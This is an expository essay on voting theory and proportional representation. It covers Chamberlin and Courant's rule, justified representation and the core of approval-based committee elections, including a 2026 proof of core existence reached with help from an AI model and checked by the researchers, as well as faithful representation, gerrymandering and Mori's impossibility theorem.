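To see what happens when voters know less, Skowron ran simulations. He placed 500 voters and 500 candidates evenly along a left-to-right line, with one issue at each voter's position. The nearer people were to an issue, the more likely they were to support it. He compared assemblies of 51 members chosen in different ways. When the members voted by majority, the assemblies gave voters almost the same total satisfaction, but the one chosen by Chamberlin and Courant's rule spread it more evenly, while the others favoured voters near the centre.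 When he removed issues to which voters were nearly indifferent, Chamberlin and Courant's rule also gave 4% more total satisfaction than electing the highest scorers.

Skowron repeated the exercise with rankings from real elections and surveys, and here Chamberlin and Courant's rule did best on both fairness and total satisfaction. He constructed the issues from the rankings, treating each voter's ranking as an issue and assuming that candidates ranked high in it were more likely to support that issue. Because this assumes that rankings predict votes, the results show only that the rule works well if they do.

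A balanced assembly can also do worse than an unbalanced one. In another of Skowron's examples, a third of the voters are on the left, a third in the centre and a third on the right, and each group has a proposal. The left and the right each want their own proposal passed and the other's rejected. Members always support their own group's proposal, and members from the left and right always oppose each other's. In all other cases, a member is equally likely to vote yes or no.

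A council with one member from each group passes the left's and the right's proposals half the time each, because the centrist's vote decides. It passes the centre's proposal three times in four, since the centrist needs only one of the other two votes. On average, voters get what they want 58% of the time. Three centrists also pass the left's and the right's proposals half the time each, but they always pass the centre's, which raises the average to 67%. Judged by outcomes, a third of the voters are better off with three centrists and nobody is worse off. But two-thirds of the voters have lost the member who would have argued their case. Skowron's model leaves out that loss because it counts only decisions, whereas Chamberlin and Courant thought being heard mattered in itself.

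Skowron also considers letting voters' preferences determine both the assembly's members and its method of decision. In one of his examples, with six voters and three seats, the best assembly under majority voting satisfies only two voters, while a well-chosen assembly that lets a randomly drawn member decide satisfies 2⅔ on average. An electorate that used the better method each time would do at least as well as one that always used the same method, but it would need to know a good deal about how the members would vote.

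### Ranking people and deciding questions

Misrepresentation scores, like the rankings they are based on, do not reflect how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. Suppose d withdraws from the village election and the council consists of a and c. Each of the forty is now represented by c, her second choice, and has a misrepresentation score of 1. That may be a small loss if c differs from d only in manner. But if c supports the bypass, which the forty oppose more than anything, nobody on the council will speak against it, and the score is still 1.

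Chamberlin and Courant could reply that a voter who cares most about the bypass should rank the candidates by their views on it. This works if she cares about one question and knows in advance that it will come up, but few voters are in that position. Ten yes-or-no questions allow 1,024 combinations of answers, so a voter with views on all ten will almost certainly disagree with her first choice about something.

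Such disagreements can reverse a decision even if every voter is represented by her favourite candidate. In the council of a and d, where a has 60 votes and d has 40, suppose a supports the bypass, while d and all of d's voters oppose it. Of the sixty who ranked a first, 45 support the bypass, and the other fifteen oppose it but prefer a on schools and taxes. The council approves the bypass by 60 votes to 40, although 55 of the 100 villagers are against it. The total misrepresentation is 0. The political scientists Scott Feld and Bernard Grofman criticised Chamberlin and Courant in 1986 because weights of this kind don't guarantee that the assembly will decide as the electorate would.

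This may be rare in large electorates. Pivato and Soh (2020), in *Weighted representative democracy*, study a system in which each voter may choose any legislator as her representative and each legislator's vote is weighted by the number of people who chose them. They prove that, when the electorate is very large, the legislature will very probably decide as a referendum would. The result depends on assumptions about how voters' opinions and choices are distributed, and it is only about what is likely, so cases like the bypass can still occur. In that case, many of the villagers who chose a happened to disagree with a, all in the same direction, while d's voters were united.

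Voters could also correct the weights on individual issues. Under *Flexible representative democracy*, each representative starts with a share of every voter's voting weight, and a voter who pays attention can move hers to a different representative on any issue. If the fifteen opponents of the bypass could move their votes from a to d on that issue, the council would reject it by 55 to 45. If every voter moved her vote on every issue to a representative who agreed with her, the result would be the same as in a direct vote. But if the council were a and b, and both supported the bypass, the fifteen could not move their votes to a representative who opposed it. Moving votes helps only if the representatives disagree, which is more likely under the rule that elected a and d than under one that seats the two highest scorers.

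## How many seats a group of a given size is owed

Giving every voter a representative doesn't settle how many seats a group should have. Chamberlin and Courant's rule can give a small group as many seats as a much larger one, and compensates by weighting the representatives' votes. Most assemblies give each member one vote, so a group's share of the seats matters a great deal. Over the past decade or so, social choice theorists have tried to define exactly what a group of a given size is owed, and in September 2026 three of them settled the field's central open question.

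### Parties, approvals and the quota

It is easy to work out how many seats each group is owed when every voter backs one party. If three parties have 30%, 30% and 40% of the voters, they should get 30, 30 and 40 of 100 seats. When the percentages don't give whole numbers of seats, electoral laws round them in several ways. One is the D'Hondt method, which gives out seats one at a time, always to the party that would have the most votes per seat after receiving it. *Proportional Representation in Approval-based Committee Voting and Beyond* (Aziz, 2018) explains that the problem becomes difficult when voters can support some of the same candidates as people outside their group, because then nobody can list the groups in advance.

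Work on this problem mostly uses approval ballots, on which a voter marks every candidate she finds acceptable. This takes less effort than ranking them all. The obvious rule is to elect the candidates with the most approvals. Suppose 12 villagers elect a council of three. Eight approve a, b and c, and the other four approve only d. Then a, b and c win, and a third of the villagers have no candidate they approve of on the council.

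The quota is the number of voters that entitles a group to one seat. In the village it is 12 ÷ 3 = 4, since three seats shared equally among twelve people come to a quarter of a seat each. The four supporters of d make up exactly one quota.

### What a group can claim

Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) proposed a minimum requirement in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*. An assembly provides justified representation if, in every group of at least a quota of voters who all approve some candidate in common, at least one voter approves a member of the assembly. The council of a, b and c fails because none of the four approves any of its members. Any council that includes d passes.

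Such a council always exists, and one can be found quickly by filling the seats one at a time, each time choosing the candidate with the most approvals among people who don't yet have an approved member. In the village this elects a, then d, and the last seat can go to anyone. To see why the method works, suppose it left a whole quota without an approved member although they all approved the same candidate. Each seat must then have gone to somebody with at least a quota of new supporters, or the group's candidate would have won it instead. The three seats would have given an approved member to at least 3 × 4 = 12 people, which is the whole village, so the group could not have been left out.

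The minimum is low enough that, if the four also approved a candidate e, a council of a, d and e would meet it, although the eight would have one member and the four would have two. Aziz and colleagues therefore added a stronger condition, extended justified representation. If a group is large enough for *j* seats and its members agree on at least *j* candidates, at least one of them must approve *j* or more council members. The eight make up two quotas and agree on three candidates, so one of them must approve at least two council members. The council of a, d and e fails because each of the eight approves only one of its members.

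No rule can guarantee this to everyone in the group, so the criterion requires it for only one person. Suppose four people elect two members. One of them approves x, y and z, and the other three approve only x, only y and only z respectively. The quota is two, so the first person forms a quota with each of the others, and all four belong to a group that deserves a member. But two seats can't satisfy all of them. Brill, Israel and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, object that criteria for groups therefore guarantee nothing to any particular person in them. They define a version for individuals, and find that all the common voting rules can fail it even when some assembly would satisfy it.

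The strongest of these requirements is the core, a notion from cooperative game theory. With *n* voters and *k* seats, a group of *s* voters may propose its own slate of up to *s* × *k*/*n* candidates, which is its share of the seats. The group has a valid complaint if every member approves more candidates on the slate than in the assembly. An assembly is in the core if no group has a valid complaint. Members no longer need to agree on the candidates they propose, as long as each is better off with the slate as a whole.

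An example in *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types*, a May 2026 paper by Becker, Greger and Peters, shows the difference. The version here replaces each of the example's three voters with six people. Eighteen people elect eighteen members, so the quota is one. Twelve people approve the same ten candidates. Six of those twelve also approve x, and the other six also approve y. The remaining six people approve eight other candidates. Suppose the ten and the eight are elected. This assembly provides extended justified representation, since the twelve agree on only ten candidates and have all of them. But it isn't in the core, because the twelve are entitled to twelve seats and could fill them with the ten plus x and y, which would give each of them eleven approved members instead of ten.

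### Thiele's rule

In the 1890s, Sweden was about to introduce universal suffrage, and its conservatives, who expected to become a minority, wanted proportional elections. Two Nordic mathematicians were debating at the time how many seats a group should get. In 1895 one of them, Thorvald Thiele of Denmark, proposed the rule now called proportional approval voting. An assembly gets 1 point for the first of its members a voter approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The assembly with the highest total across all voters wins.

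| Council | Each of the eight | Each of the four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 | 0 | 14.67 |
| a, b and d | 1 + 1/2 | 1 | 16 |

The village therefore elects a, b and d (or an equivalent council, since a, b and c have the same supporters).

Thiele's fractions work because of how the total score changes when one member replaces another. Adding d to a council of a, b and c gains 4 points, one for each of d's supporters. If c is then removed to bring the council back to three members, c's eight supporters lose a third of a point each, or 2.67 in all, so the exchange gains 1.33 points.

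The same thing happens whenever extended justified representation fails. Some group of *j* quotas then agrees on a losing candidate, and each person in the group has at most *j* − 1 approved members. Electing that candidate adds at least 1/*j* for each of them, so the score rises by at least a quota, *n*/*k*. The enlarged assembly has *k* + 1 members. A voter with three approved members would lose a third of a point if any one of them were removed, so when we add up the losses from removing each member in turn, every voter contributes at most 1. The losses total at most *n*, so there is at least one member whose removal lowers the score by no more than *n*/(*k* + 1). That is less than the gain, so the original assembly can't have had the highest score. Aziz and colleagues showed that no other weights in place of 1, 1/2, 1/3 have this guarantee.

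Finding the best assembly takes too long in large elections. Thiele suggested filling the seats one by one instead, and Sweden briefly used this method in the early 1900s, but it can fail even plain justified representation.

Thiele's rule doesn't guarantee the core either. In the election with eighteen seats, replacing one of the eight candidates with x would add 6/11 of a point to the score and subtract 6/8, so the assembly that the twelve can complain about scores higher.

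### The proof that the core is never empty

Every known rule chose an assembly outside the core in some election, and for years nobody knew whether every election had a core assembly. Peters (2025), in *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats*, proved that there is always one with up to eight seats, because Thiele's rule finds it if ties are broken the right way. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness*, used a computer to search for the electorates in which the core comes closest to being empty, and found none empty with up to seven candidates, however many people voted. In May 2026 Becker and colleagues showed the same for electorates whose ballots are of at most seven types. Goel, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election*, showed it for up to eight voters.

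Later that September Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, proved that every election with approval ballots has an assembly in the core. The proof uses imaginary money. Each voter has one unit, spends some of it on elected candidates she approves, and keeps the rest in reserve. The payments must meet four conditions:

- Each voter's payments and reserve add up to 1.
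- Each voter's reserve is at least as large as any single payment she makes.
- The supporters of each losing candidate hold less than a quota in reserve between them.
- Each winning candidate receives at most a quota in payments.

An assembly is in the core if such payments exist for it. For the council of a, b and d, let each of the eight pay a third to a and a third to b and keep a third, and let each of the four pay a half to d and keep a half. The only loser is c, whose supporters have 8 × 1/3 = 2.67 in reserve, less than the quota of 4. Candidates a and b receive 2.67 each and d receives 2, so all four conditions hold. For the council of a, b and c, the four supporters of d have nobody to pay, so they have 4 in reserve, which is not less than the quota, whatever the other eight pay.

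To see why the conditions rule out complaints, suppose that some group has one, and imagine its members paying for their slate. Each voter pays what she paid before for each candidate on the slate who is already in the assembly, and an amount equal to her reserve for each new candidate she approves. Because she prefers the slate, she gains more approved candidates than she gives up. Each new candidate costs her at least as much as any old one, so the new payments make up for all those she drops and leave at least one extra payment, equal to her reserve. She therefore pays at least 1 in total, so the group pays at least one unit per person.

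Old members on the slate get at most a quota each and new ones get less, so the slate as a whole collects less than a quota per candidate. The group therefore has fewer people than a slate of that size requires. In the village, the eight would like a, b and c. Each would give a third of a unit to each of the three candidates, for a total of 8 units, but three seats require 12 people.

Thiele's rule nearly meets these conditions. If each voter divides her unit evenly among her approved members and her reserve, an assembly with the highest score always satisfies the first three, but its winners may receive too much. In the election with eighteen seats, each of the twelve gives 1/11 to each of their ten shared members, so each of those members receives 12/11, which exceeds the quota of 1. If we cap what each member receives at 1, the twelve can give at most 10 of their 12 units. At least 2 units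 stay in reserve, so either the six supporters of x or the six supporters of y hold a full quota, which is too much support for a losing candidate. An assembly of the ten, x, y and six of the eight satisfies all four conditions with even divisions.

Becker and colleagues' new rule takes the cap into account from the start. It maximises what they call harmonic entropy, which measures how evenly a voter has divided her unit. An even division into three parts scores 1 + 1/2, the same as Thiele gives a voter with two approved members. An uneven division into three parts scores less. For example, one half, a third and a sixth score about 1.30. The definition comes from an operation in which a voter makes room for one more payment by trimming her largest amounts down to a common level. Each time she does this, her score rises by her largest amount before the trimming, which is her reserve. Repeating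 the operation eventually makes all the parts equal. The scores of equal divisions are known, so subtracting the rises along the way gives the score of the original division.

For each possible assembly, the rule finds the payments with the highest total score that satisfy every condition except the one about losing candidates. It then elects the assembly with the highest total. In the village the cap makes no difference, so the totals are again 14.67 and 16.

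The remaining condition then follows by Thiele's exchange argument. If a losing candidate's supporters held a quota in reserve, adding that candidate would raise the total by at least *n*/*k*. Becker and colleagues prove that removing some member would then lower the total by at most *n*/(*k* + 1). The resulting assembly would have a higher total than the winning one, which is impossible.

The argument considers only single exchanges, so it does not require finding the best assembly, which is as hard as finding the best one under Thiele's rule. A computer can start with any assembly and keep exchanging one member for another as long as each exchange raises the total by more than a small fixed amount. When it stops, the assembly is in the core. The proof shows that this takes at most 44 exchanges for three seats and 644 for ten, whatever the number of voters. The running time is polynomial,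 meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the election.

Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, has confirmed the existence theorem for the ordinary quota, which is the number of voters divided by the number of seats. The paper also extends the result to the smaller Droop quota, which divides the voters by one more than the number of seats and which a group must exceed. If 100 people elect three members, the ordinary quota is 33⅓, so a majority of 51 can claim only one seat. The Droop quota is 25, so the 51 can claim two, a majority of the seats.

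OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found both the rule and the proof in a long session with the researchers, who had hoped only for an assembly close to the core. They repeatedly asked for a better bound, which led the model to the idea of comparing payments. They also suggested aiming for a property slightly stronger than the core, and the four conditions turned out to express exactly that property. The researchers then checked and rewrote the argument.

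An assembly is Pareto optimal if no other would give somebody more approved members and nobody fewer. The new rule's best assembly is always Pareto optimal, but the one that the quick search finds may not be. Dong (2026), in *Jointly Satisfying Pareto Optimality and Justified Representation is NP-Hard*, proved that no fast general method can find an assembly that satisfies both Pareto optimality and plain justified representation, unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. Skowron (2026), in *Core Up-To-One for Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities*, adapted harmonic entropy to projects with different costs, where it achieves a slightly weaker version of the core.

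### Equal satisfaction or equal power

A core assembly always exists, but that doesn't settle whether a village should want one. Edvard Phragmén, the Swedish mathematician who argued with Thiele, thought of voters as having equal amounts of voting power to spend, which leads to different assemblies from Thiele's.

In the method of equal shares, a modern rule in Phragmén's spirit, a seat costs 1 and each voter starts with an equal share of the cost of all the seats. Supporters of a candidate pool their money, and the rule keeps electing the candidate who costs each supporter least. In the village everyone starts with a quarter. The eight pay an eighth each for a and an eighth each for b, and have nothing left for c. The four spend everything on d. The result is a, b and d, the same council that Thiele's rule elects, but *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* (Peters and Skowron, 2019)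 gives an example where the two approaches choose different outcomes.

Six people elect candidates to twelve seats. Persons 1, 2 and 3 all approve the same three candidates, and each also approves one candidate whom nobody else approves. Persons 4, 5 and 6 each approve three candidates whom nobody else approves.

| | Equal spending power | Thiele's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Seats for candidates of persons 1 to 3 | 6 | 3 |
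| Approved members for each of them | 4 | 3 |
| Seats for candidates of persons 4 to 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Approved members for each of them | 2 | 3 |

Thiele's rule gives everybody three approved members, but half the electorate has chosen only a quarter of the seats. Persons 1 to 3 could complain that they lose seats because they agree with one another. Under equal spending power, each half of the electorate fills half the seats, but person 4 could complain of getting half as many approved members as person 1 for having unusual tastes.

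The core partly supports persons 1 to 3. They can claim six seats, so they have a valid complaint if none of their individual candidates wins. But Peters and Skowron show that in any core assembly here, one person has four approved members and another has two, even though moving one seat would leave both with three. They conclude that the core is mainly about stability, not fairness. They also prove that no rule based only on how many approved members each voter has can always elect a core assembly. This result doesn't apply to the new rule, because its payments depend on which voters share a member.

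One could argue that agreement should count in a group's favor, since satisfying three people takes one seat if the same member satisfies them all, but three seats if each needs a different member. This is a good argument if seats are a common resource to which everyone has an equal claim. It is weaker if the aim is to leave people equally well off, because people don't choose to have rare opinions.

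Phragmén's own objection to Thiele's rule concerned candidates whom everybody approves. Suppose 3,000 people approve a and four candidates of party B, while 1,000 approve a and four candidates of party C, and there are five seats. Phragmén's rule elects a, three from B and one from C. Thiele's rule elects a and all four from B, with 7,850 points to 7,750, because a already counts as an approved member for C's voters. If those voters had left a off their ballots, one of C's candidates would have won a seat, and a could still have won. Phragmén considered this a very serious flaw because it discourages parties from agreeing on a candidate. The core rules out neither assembly, since C's voters are entitled to one seat and have at least one approved member in both.

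The new rule also does not give everyone equal spending power. In an example from Becker and colleagues, thirteen people fill two seats. Five approve a and b, five approve a and c, and three approve d. The rule elects a and d, although d's three supporters make up less than half a quota. Equal spending power would give the second seat to b or c. The core sets a minimum for each group, and here every group gets its minimum whether the second seat goes to b, c or d.

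Baychkov (2026), in *Beyond the Limits of Welfarism*, suggests that a rule might leave such seats empty at first. The rule would subtract a quota from Thiele's score for every seat filled. With eleven people and three seats, the quota is 3⅔. Nine people approve the most popular candidate, and seven of those nine approve the next. Electing the most popular adds 9 points, which is more than the quota. Electing the next would add only 7 × 1/2 = 3.5, which is less, so two seats stay empty. The village can then fill them on other grounds, such as representing people who have no representative yet. Thiele's rule would have filled all three seats, giving the last to a candidate with two supporters. Baychkov proves that the new rule still satisfies extended justified representation and that, if everyone had an equal budget, each winner's supporters could pay for the seat. Baychkov also reports work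 by Aziz and Vollen (October 2026) showing that some core assemblies meet this last condition too.

### What counting approved members measures

All these results measure how well an assembly serves a voter by the number of members she approves, which may not be the same as how well it represents her. *Deliberation and Voting in Approval-Based Multi-Winner Elections* (2023) counts a voter as represented if she approves at least one member, and treats the total number of approved members as a measure of welfare. On that view, which is close to Chamberlin and Courant's, a second advocate for the eight villagers adds nothing to their representation.

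The usual reply is that members also vote, and two votes are worth more than one. But extra votes may change nothing, as with the two councillors who opposed the bypass, and counting approved members does not capture this. If a and b always agree, electing d instead of c removes the four's valid complaint without changing any decision.

Under the ordinary quota, an assembly in the core can give control to the smaller side. Suppose 100 people elect three members, and 51 approve one party's candidates while 49 approve the other's. An assembly with one member from the larger party and two from the smaller is in the core, because the 51 people are entitled to only one seat and have it. The smaller party's two members can then win every vote. The Droop quota rules out this assembly, which is a good reason to prefer it for councils and parliaments.

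The models make better sense if the assembly is itself the outcome. Berker and colleagues point out that the "committee" may be a set of sites for public buildings or of times for meetings. Becker and colleagues add that the voters may be criteria with different weights that one person uses to choose a set of objects. Suppose the village is choosing events for three summer evenings, where a, b and c are concerts and d is a football match. If the four football supporters get d, they get their evening of football, and no majority can take it away later because nobody votes afterwards.

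A group's claim to its share is also easier to accept here. Berker and colleagues describe the core as a kind of fair taxation, in which no group would do better by withdrawing with its own contribution. Four people who paid a third of the cost of the summer programme could in principle take their money and put on a football match, but a group with a third of the votes for a council can't take one councillor away and govern itself.

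## Assemblies that decide as the whole electorate would

A council can include every voter's favourite candidate and still approve a bypass that 55% of villagers oppose. This can happen even when seats are shared out by group size, since members may disagree with their own supporters on a particular question. Anyone who objects to such results can judge an assembly by whether the electorate would have made the same decisions by voting directly.

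### Faithful representation

Feld and Grofman (1986), in *On the Possibility of Faithfully Representative Committees*, turned this test into a definition. An assembly faithfully represents an electorate if, for every pair of alternatives, its members would sincerely choose the one the electorate prefers, and by the same margin (the winner's votes minus the loser's). Members may have different numbers of votes.

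Suppose 100 villagers are considering three plans, A, B and C, for the empty plot. Twenty rank them A, B, C; forty rank them B, C, A; twenty rank them C, A, B; and twenty rank them A, C, B. A council has three members with 20 votes each. One ranks the plans A, B, C; another B, C, A; and the third C, A, B.

| Pair | The 100 villagers | The council | Margin in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 to 40 | 40 to 20 | 20 for A |
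| B against C | 60 to 40 | 40 to 20 | 20 for B |
| C against A | 60 to 40 | 40 to 20 | 20 for C |

The council reproduces every margin, although no member holds the ranking A, C, B. Twenty villagers hold that ranking, and forty hold its reverse, B, C, A. On every pair, a villager from one group cancels a villager from the other, so removing twenty from each changes no margin. That leaves twenty villagers for each of the three rankings on the council.

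*Partial single-peakedness* (Feld and Grofman 1986), a companion paper, works out this method of cancelling. Three alternatives can be ranked in six ways without ties, which form three pairs of opposites: ABC and CBA, BCA and ACB, CAB and BAC. Subtracting the smaller number of voters from the larger in each pair leaves at most three rankings. In the village the differences are 20 − 0, 40 − 20 and 20 − 0, which are the votes of the three members. The paper also proves that a majority cycle remains only if the leftover rankings are three like these and none of them has a majority of the leftover voters. Each has a third here, so the village has a cycle. Its council, being faithful, has the same cycle and is no better able to settle on a plan.

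Feld and Grofman proved that an electorate of any size can have a faithful assembly with at most *m*(*m* − 1)/2 members, where *m* is the number of alternatives. This bound, which is six members for four alternatives and 45 for ten, is the number of pairs of alternatives. One way to see why it holds is to start with an assembly of all the voters and remove members. If there are more members than pairs, the numbers of votes held by several members can always be changed together, in fixed proportions, without changing any margin. The simplest case is to take one vote each from two members with opposite rankings. The change continues until some member has no votes left. That member is removed, and the process repeats until there are no more members than pairs.

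The members' preferences can also all fit a single line, even if the voters' don't. Each member's preferences will then be either single-peaked or single-troughed. A member with single-troughed preferences likes one point on the line least, and prefers alternatives more the further they are from it in either direction. For example, a villager who wants either a tiny, cheap swimming pool or an Olympic one, and nothing in between, has single-troughed preferences. With three alternatives, every ranking is single-peaked or single-troughed, but with four, only 14 of the 24 possible rankings are.

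Two such members can cancel each other's votes on every pair of alternatives except one. Suppose four plans lie on a line in the order A, B, C, D. One member ranks them B, A, C, D, which is single-peaked, and another ranks them D, A, C, B, which is single-troughed. Both prefer A to C, but they disagree about the other five pairs. If they have ten votes each, they add 20 to A's margin over C and nothing to any other margin. Since two such members exist for every pair of alternatives, an assembly made up of them can produce any set of margins, and trimming then reduces the assembly's size.

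A legislature whose members all argue in terms of left and right may still decide as an electorate whose preferences fit those terms much less neatly would. Feld and Grofman (1988), in *Ideological Consistency as a Collective Phenomenon*, made the related point that an electorate's collective preferences can fit a left-to-right line even when most of its members' own preferences do not, using the American electorate of 1980 as an example.

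### What happens to the voters who cancel out

On each pair of plans, at least one council member agrees with the twenty villagers who rank the plans A, C, B. But no member would argue for their whole ranking, and the forty who rank the plans B, C, A have only as many votes on the council as groups half their size.

With only two alternatives, the bound allows an assembly of one member. When the town split 60 to 40 over the bypass, a single councillor in favour, with 20 votes, would have represented it faithfully, but the forty opponents would have had no representative. If the town had split 50 to 50, every margin would have been zero, and a council with no members would have met the definition. The definition therefore covers only the right to decide, and not what Mill and Naville called the right to representation.

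Cancelling can leave far more people than this with almost no influence. The companion paper considers an electorate in which a small group has consistent left-to-right views and everyone else's rankings are in effect random. If 990,000 voters rank at random, the margin between any two options will typically be about a thousand votes. A united group of 10,000 therefore decides the outcome, and an assembly that decides as the whole electorate would mostly represents that 1%. Feld and Grofman use this to explain why real majorities seldom cycle. The explanation is a good one, but it also implies that an assembly can match the electorate on every decision while 99% of voters have almost no effect on who sits in it.

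Proportional representation has the opposite weakness. Suppose that each of the village's three plans has a party, and that parties have votes on the council in proportion to villagers' first choices. Party A gets 40 votes, party B 40 and party C 20. Half of A's supporters prefer B to C and half prefer C to B, so the village would choose B over C by 60 to 40. If A's members all prefer B, the council chooses B by 80 to 20, which is far too large a margin. If they all prefer C, the council chooses C by 60 to 40. The council matches the village only if A's members split as their voters do, and a count of first choices can't ensure that. Chamberlin and Courant's rule gives the same result if each party has one candidate, because every villager is then represented by her first choice and the candidates have 40, 40 and 20 votes.

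Faithful representation also has practical problems. Working out the members' votes requires knowing the electorate's margin on every pair, and anyone who knew that would already know all the decisions. The assembly becomes useful when a new question comes up, but it may then no longer be faithful. If a fourth plan appears, the three members can rank it wherever they like. Feld and Grofman discuss mechanisms that may cope with new alternatives. Jaworski and Skowron, in *Evaluating Committees for Representative Democracies*, assume that nobody knows the issues at election time, so voters can judge only how similar each candidate's views are to their own.

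### Districts that reverse a majority

Most real assemblies represent districts. Members who follow their own districts' majorities can defeat the majority of the whole electorate, as in the bypass example with redrawn wards. Suppose fifteen people in three districts vote on a proposal.

| | For | Against | The member votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 3 | 2 | for |
| District 2 | 3 | 2 | for |
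| District 3 | 0 | 5 | against |
| Total | 6 | 9 | 2 to 1 for |

The assembly passes the proposal although only six of the fifteen voters support it. If someone redraws the boundaries so that every district has two supporters and three opponents, the assembly rejects the same proposal by 3 to 0. *The Referendum Paradox* describes this kind of reversal as unavoidable under simple majority, though less likely in homogeneous electorates, and notes that it is familiar from American presidential elections. Drawing boundaries on purpose to get such results is called gerrymandering.

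The economist Christopher Chambers asked which voting rules would make gerrymandering pointless. A rule has representative consistency if it gives the same result however any group of voters is divided into districts. Each district first applies the rule to its own voters. The rule is then applied to the whole group, with every voter counted as if she had voted for her district's result. This outcome must match the one the rule gives when applied directly to all the voters. Majority rule fails because, in the example, ten people count as supporters at the second stage although only six are.

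*Consistent representative democracy* (Chambers, 2007) combined this with two modest conditions. If everyone votes for the same alternative, it wins, and it doesn't matter who cast which vote. When the list of alternatives is finite, the only rules that satisfy all these conditions are what Chambers calls partial priority rules. Such a rule uses a fixed order of priority to give each pair of alternatives a result, which is either one of the two or a third with priority over both. It reaches the outcome by combining all the votes in this way. If library and park combine to give the empty plot, then 99 votes for the library and one for the park leave the plot empty, just as 50 votes for each would. In a yes-or-no vote, the rule might be that a single no defeats the proposal. Every district with an opponent then votes no, so the district boundaries don't affect the outcome, but any opponents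 beyond the first don't affect it either.

Chambers (2005), in *An axiomatic theory of political representation*, explains how to avoid such rules. Suppose people vote only for a library or a park, and each gets some votes. Under the same three conditions, either the outcome is the same whatever the numbers, or each share of the votes produces a different outcome.

To see why there is nothing in between, suppose a rule chooses the library whether 6 or 7 people in 10 vote for it, as majority rule would.

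- Merging groups with these two results must give the library again, since everybody in them counts as a library voter. The rule therefore chooses the library for every share between 60% and 70%.
- Now add one park voter as a separate district. The other ten people count as ten library voters in both cases, so the rule must treat 6 in 11 and 7 in 11 alike. This new range of shares, 55% to 64%, overlaps the old one, so it too must give the library.
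- Adding more park voters extends the range down towards 0%, and adding library voters extends it up towards 100%. A single vote for the library is then enough to secure it.

A rule that takes account of numbers and ignores boundaries therefore needs infinitely many possible outcomes. Proportional representation has them if we treat the make-up of the assembly as the outcome. In the fifteen-voter example, two districts each elect a delegation that is 60% in favour, and the third elects one that is entirely against. The average is 40%, the share of supporters among the fifteen, and any other division into equal districts would give the same average. The match is exact only if seats can be split as finely as votes. The assembly must still turn its make-up into a decision. If its members vote by majority, it will reject the proposal, as the fifteen voters would have.

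Chambers also found rules that come as close as one likes to giving each district a single member. One such rule for yes-or-no votes turns a share *p* of yes votes into *p*²⁰/(*p*²⁰ + (1 − *p*)²⁰). A district with 60% in favour gets 0.9997, almost a plain yes. To combine districts, one converts their results back into shares, averages the shares and applies the formula again. The fifteen voters' overall result is 0.0003, almost a plain no. If these numbers are probabilities, the majority in each district nearly always gets what it wants, and so does the majority of the electorate. This works because the tiny gap between 0.9997 and 1 depends on how many people disagreed, so the shares can be recovered. It is hard to imagine a legislature working this way. For three or more alternatives, Chambers found that the plain proportional rule is essentially the only natural one left.

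### Rankings in place of votes

Chambers's voters each name one alternative. Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, asked whether a rule could avoid the problem by using full rankings. Each district would aggregate its voters' rankings into one ranking, and the rule would then aggregate those, counting each as many times as the district has voters. He required four things of a social welfare function:

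- Representative consistency: the division into districts never affects the final ranking.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one alternative to another, so does the group.
- Anonymity: exchanging rankings between people changes nothing.
- Neutrality: the rule favours no alternative because of its name.

Mori proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are four or more alternatives. Unlike Arrow's theorem, this result does not require the group's ranking of two alternatives to be independent of the other alternatives.

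With three alternatives or fewer, exactly two rules pass, and neither is attractive. One ties everybody's first choices at the top, then does the same with the remaining alternatives. If 99 villagers rank the plans A, B, C and one ranks them C, B, A, this rule ties A and C for first place and puts B last, although 99 people prefer B to C. The other rule works upwards from last choices in the same way.

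Mori shows that the first rule fails once there is a fourth alternative. Three voters rank the plans A, B, D, C; A, C, B, D; and B, A, C, D. Applied to all three voters at once, the rule ties A with B at the top and C with D below them. But if the first two voters form a district, its ranking is A, then B and C tied, then D. This ranking loses the first voter's preference for D over C, so the final ranking puts C above D instead of tying them.

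The Borda count fails for a similar reason. Person 1 puts the library first and is indifferent between the park and the car park. Person 2 is indifferent among all three. Person 3 puts the park first and is indifferent between the other two. Each person gives an alternative one point for itself and one for each other alternative they rank no higher than it.

| | Library | Park | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
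| All three people at once | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Persons 1 and 2 as a district, then with person 3 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The district's totals are 6, 5 and 5, so its ranking matches person 1's. At the second stage that ranking counts for two people, so person 2, who was indifferent, is counted as voting for the library. If the district reported its points instead of its ranking, the totals would add up to 8, 8 and 7 wherever the boundaries were drawn.

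This suggests that rankings contain too little information, and Mori tested that idea by letting people express more. In the second version of the theorem, each person has preferences over lotteries, such as an even chance of the library or the car park against the certainty of the park. These preferences show where the park falls between the other two for that person. The impossibility remains, and it now begins at three alternatives. One natural rule scales each person's values so that the worst alternative is 0 and the best is 1, then adds them up. It fails in the same way as Borda's, because the scaling makes a district with one indifferent member and one keen member count as two keen people. If we also require the group to favour an alternative whenever somebody does and nobody objects, no rule can have representative consistency with three or more alternatives, even if we drop anonymity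 and neutrality. Even a dictatorship fails, because the dictator may be indifferent where others care.

### Ways out

Dropping any one of Mori's four conditions allows a rule that satisfies the other three. Without weak Pareto, the group can declare everything tied. Without anonymity, it can put people in a fixed order and adopt the ranking of whoever comes first among those voting. Without neutrality, it can put the possible rankings in a fixed order and adopt the first one that any voter holds. Nobody would choose these rules, so in practice an electorate with districts gives up representative consistency. That may be acceptable, because the condition covers every possible division of the voters, whereas an independent boundary commission would consider only a few. But Mori also cites other researchers' impossibility theorems for two-party elections with geographical constraints.

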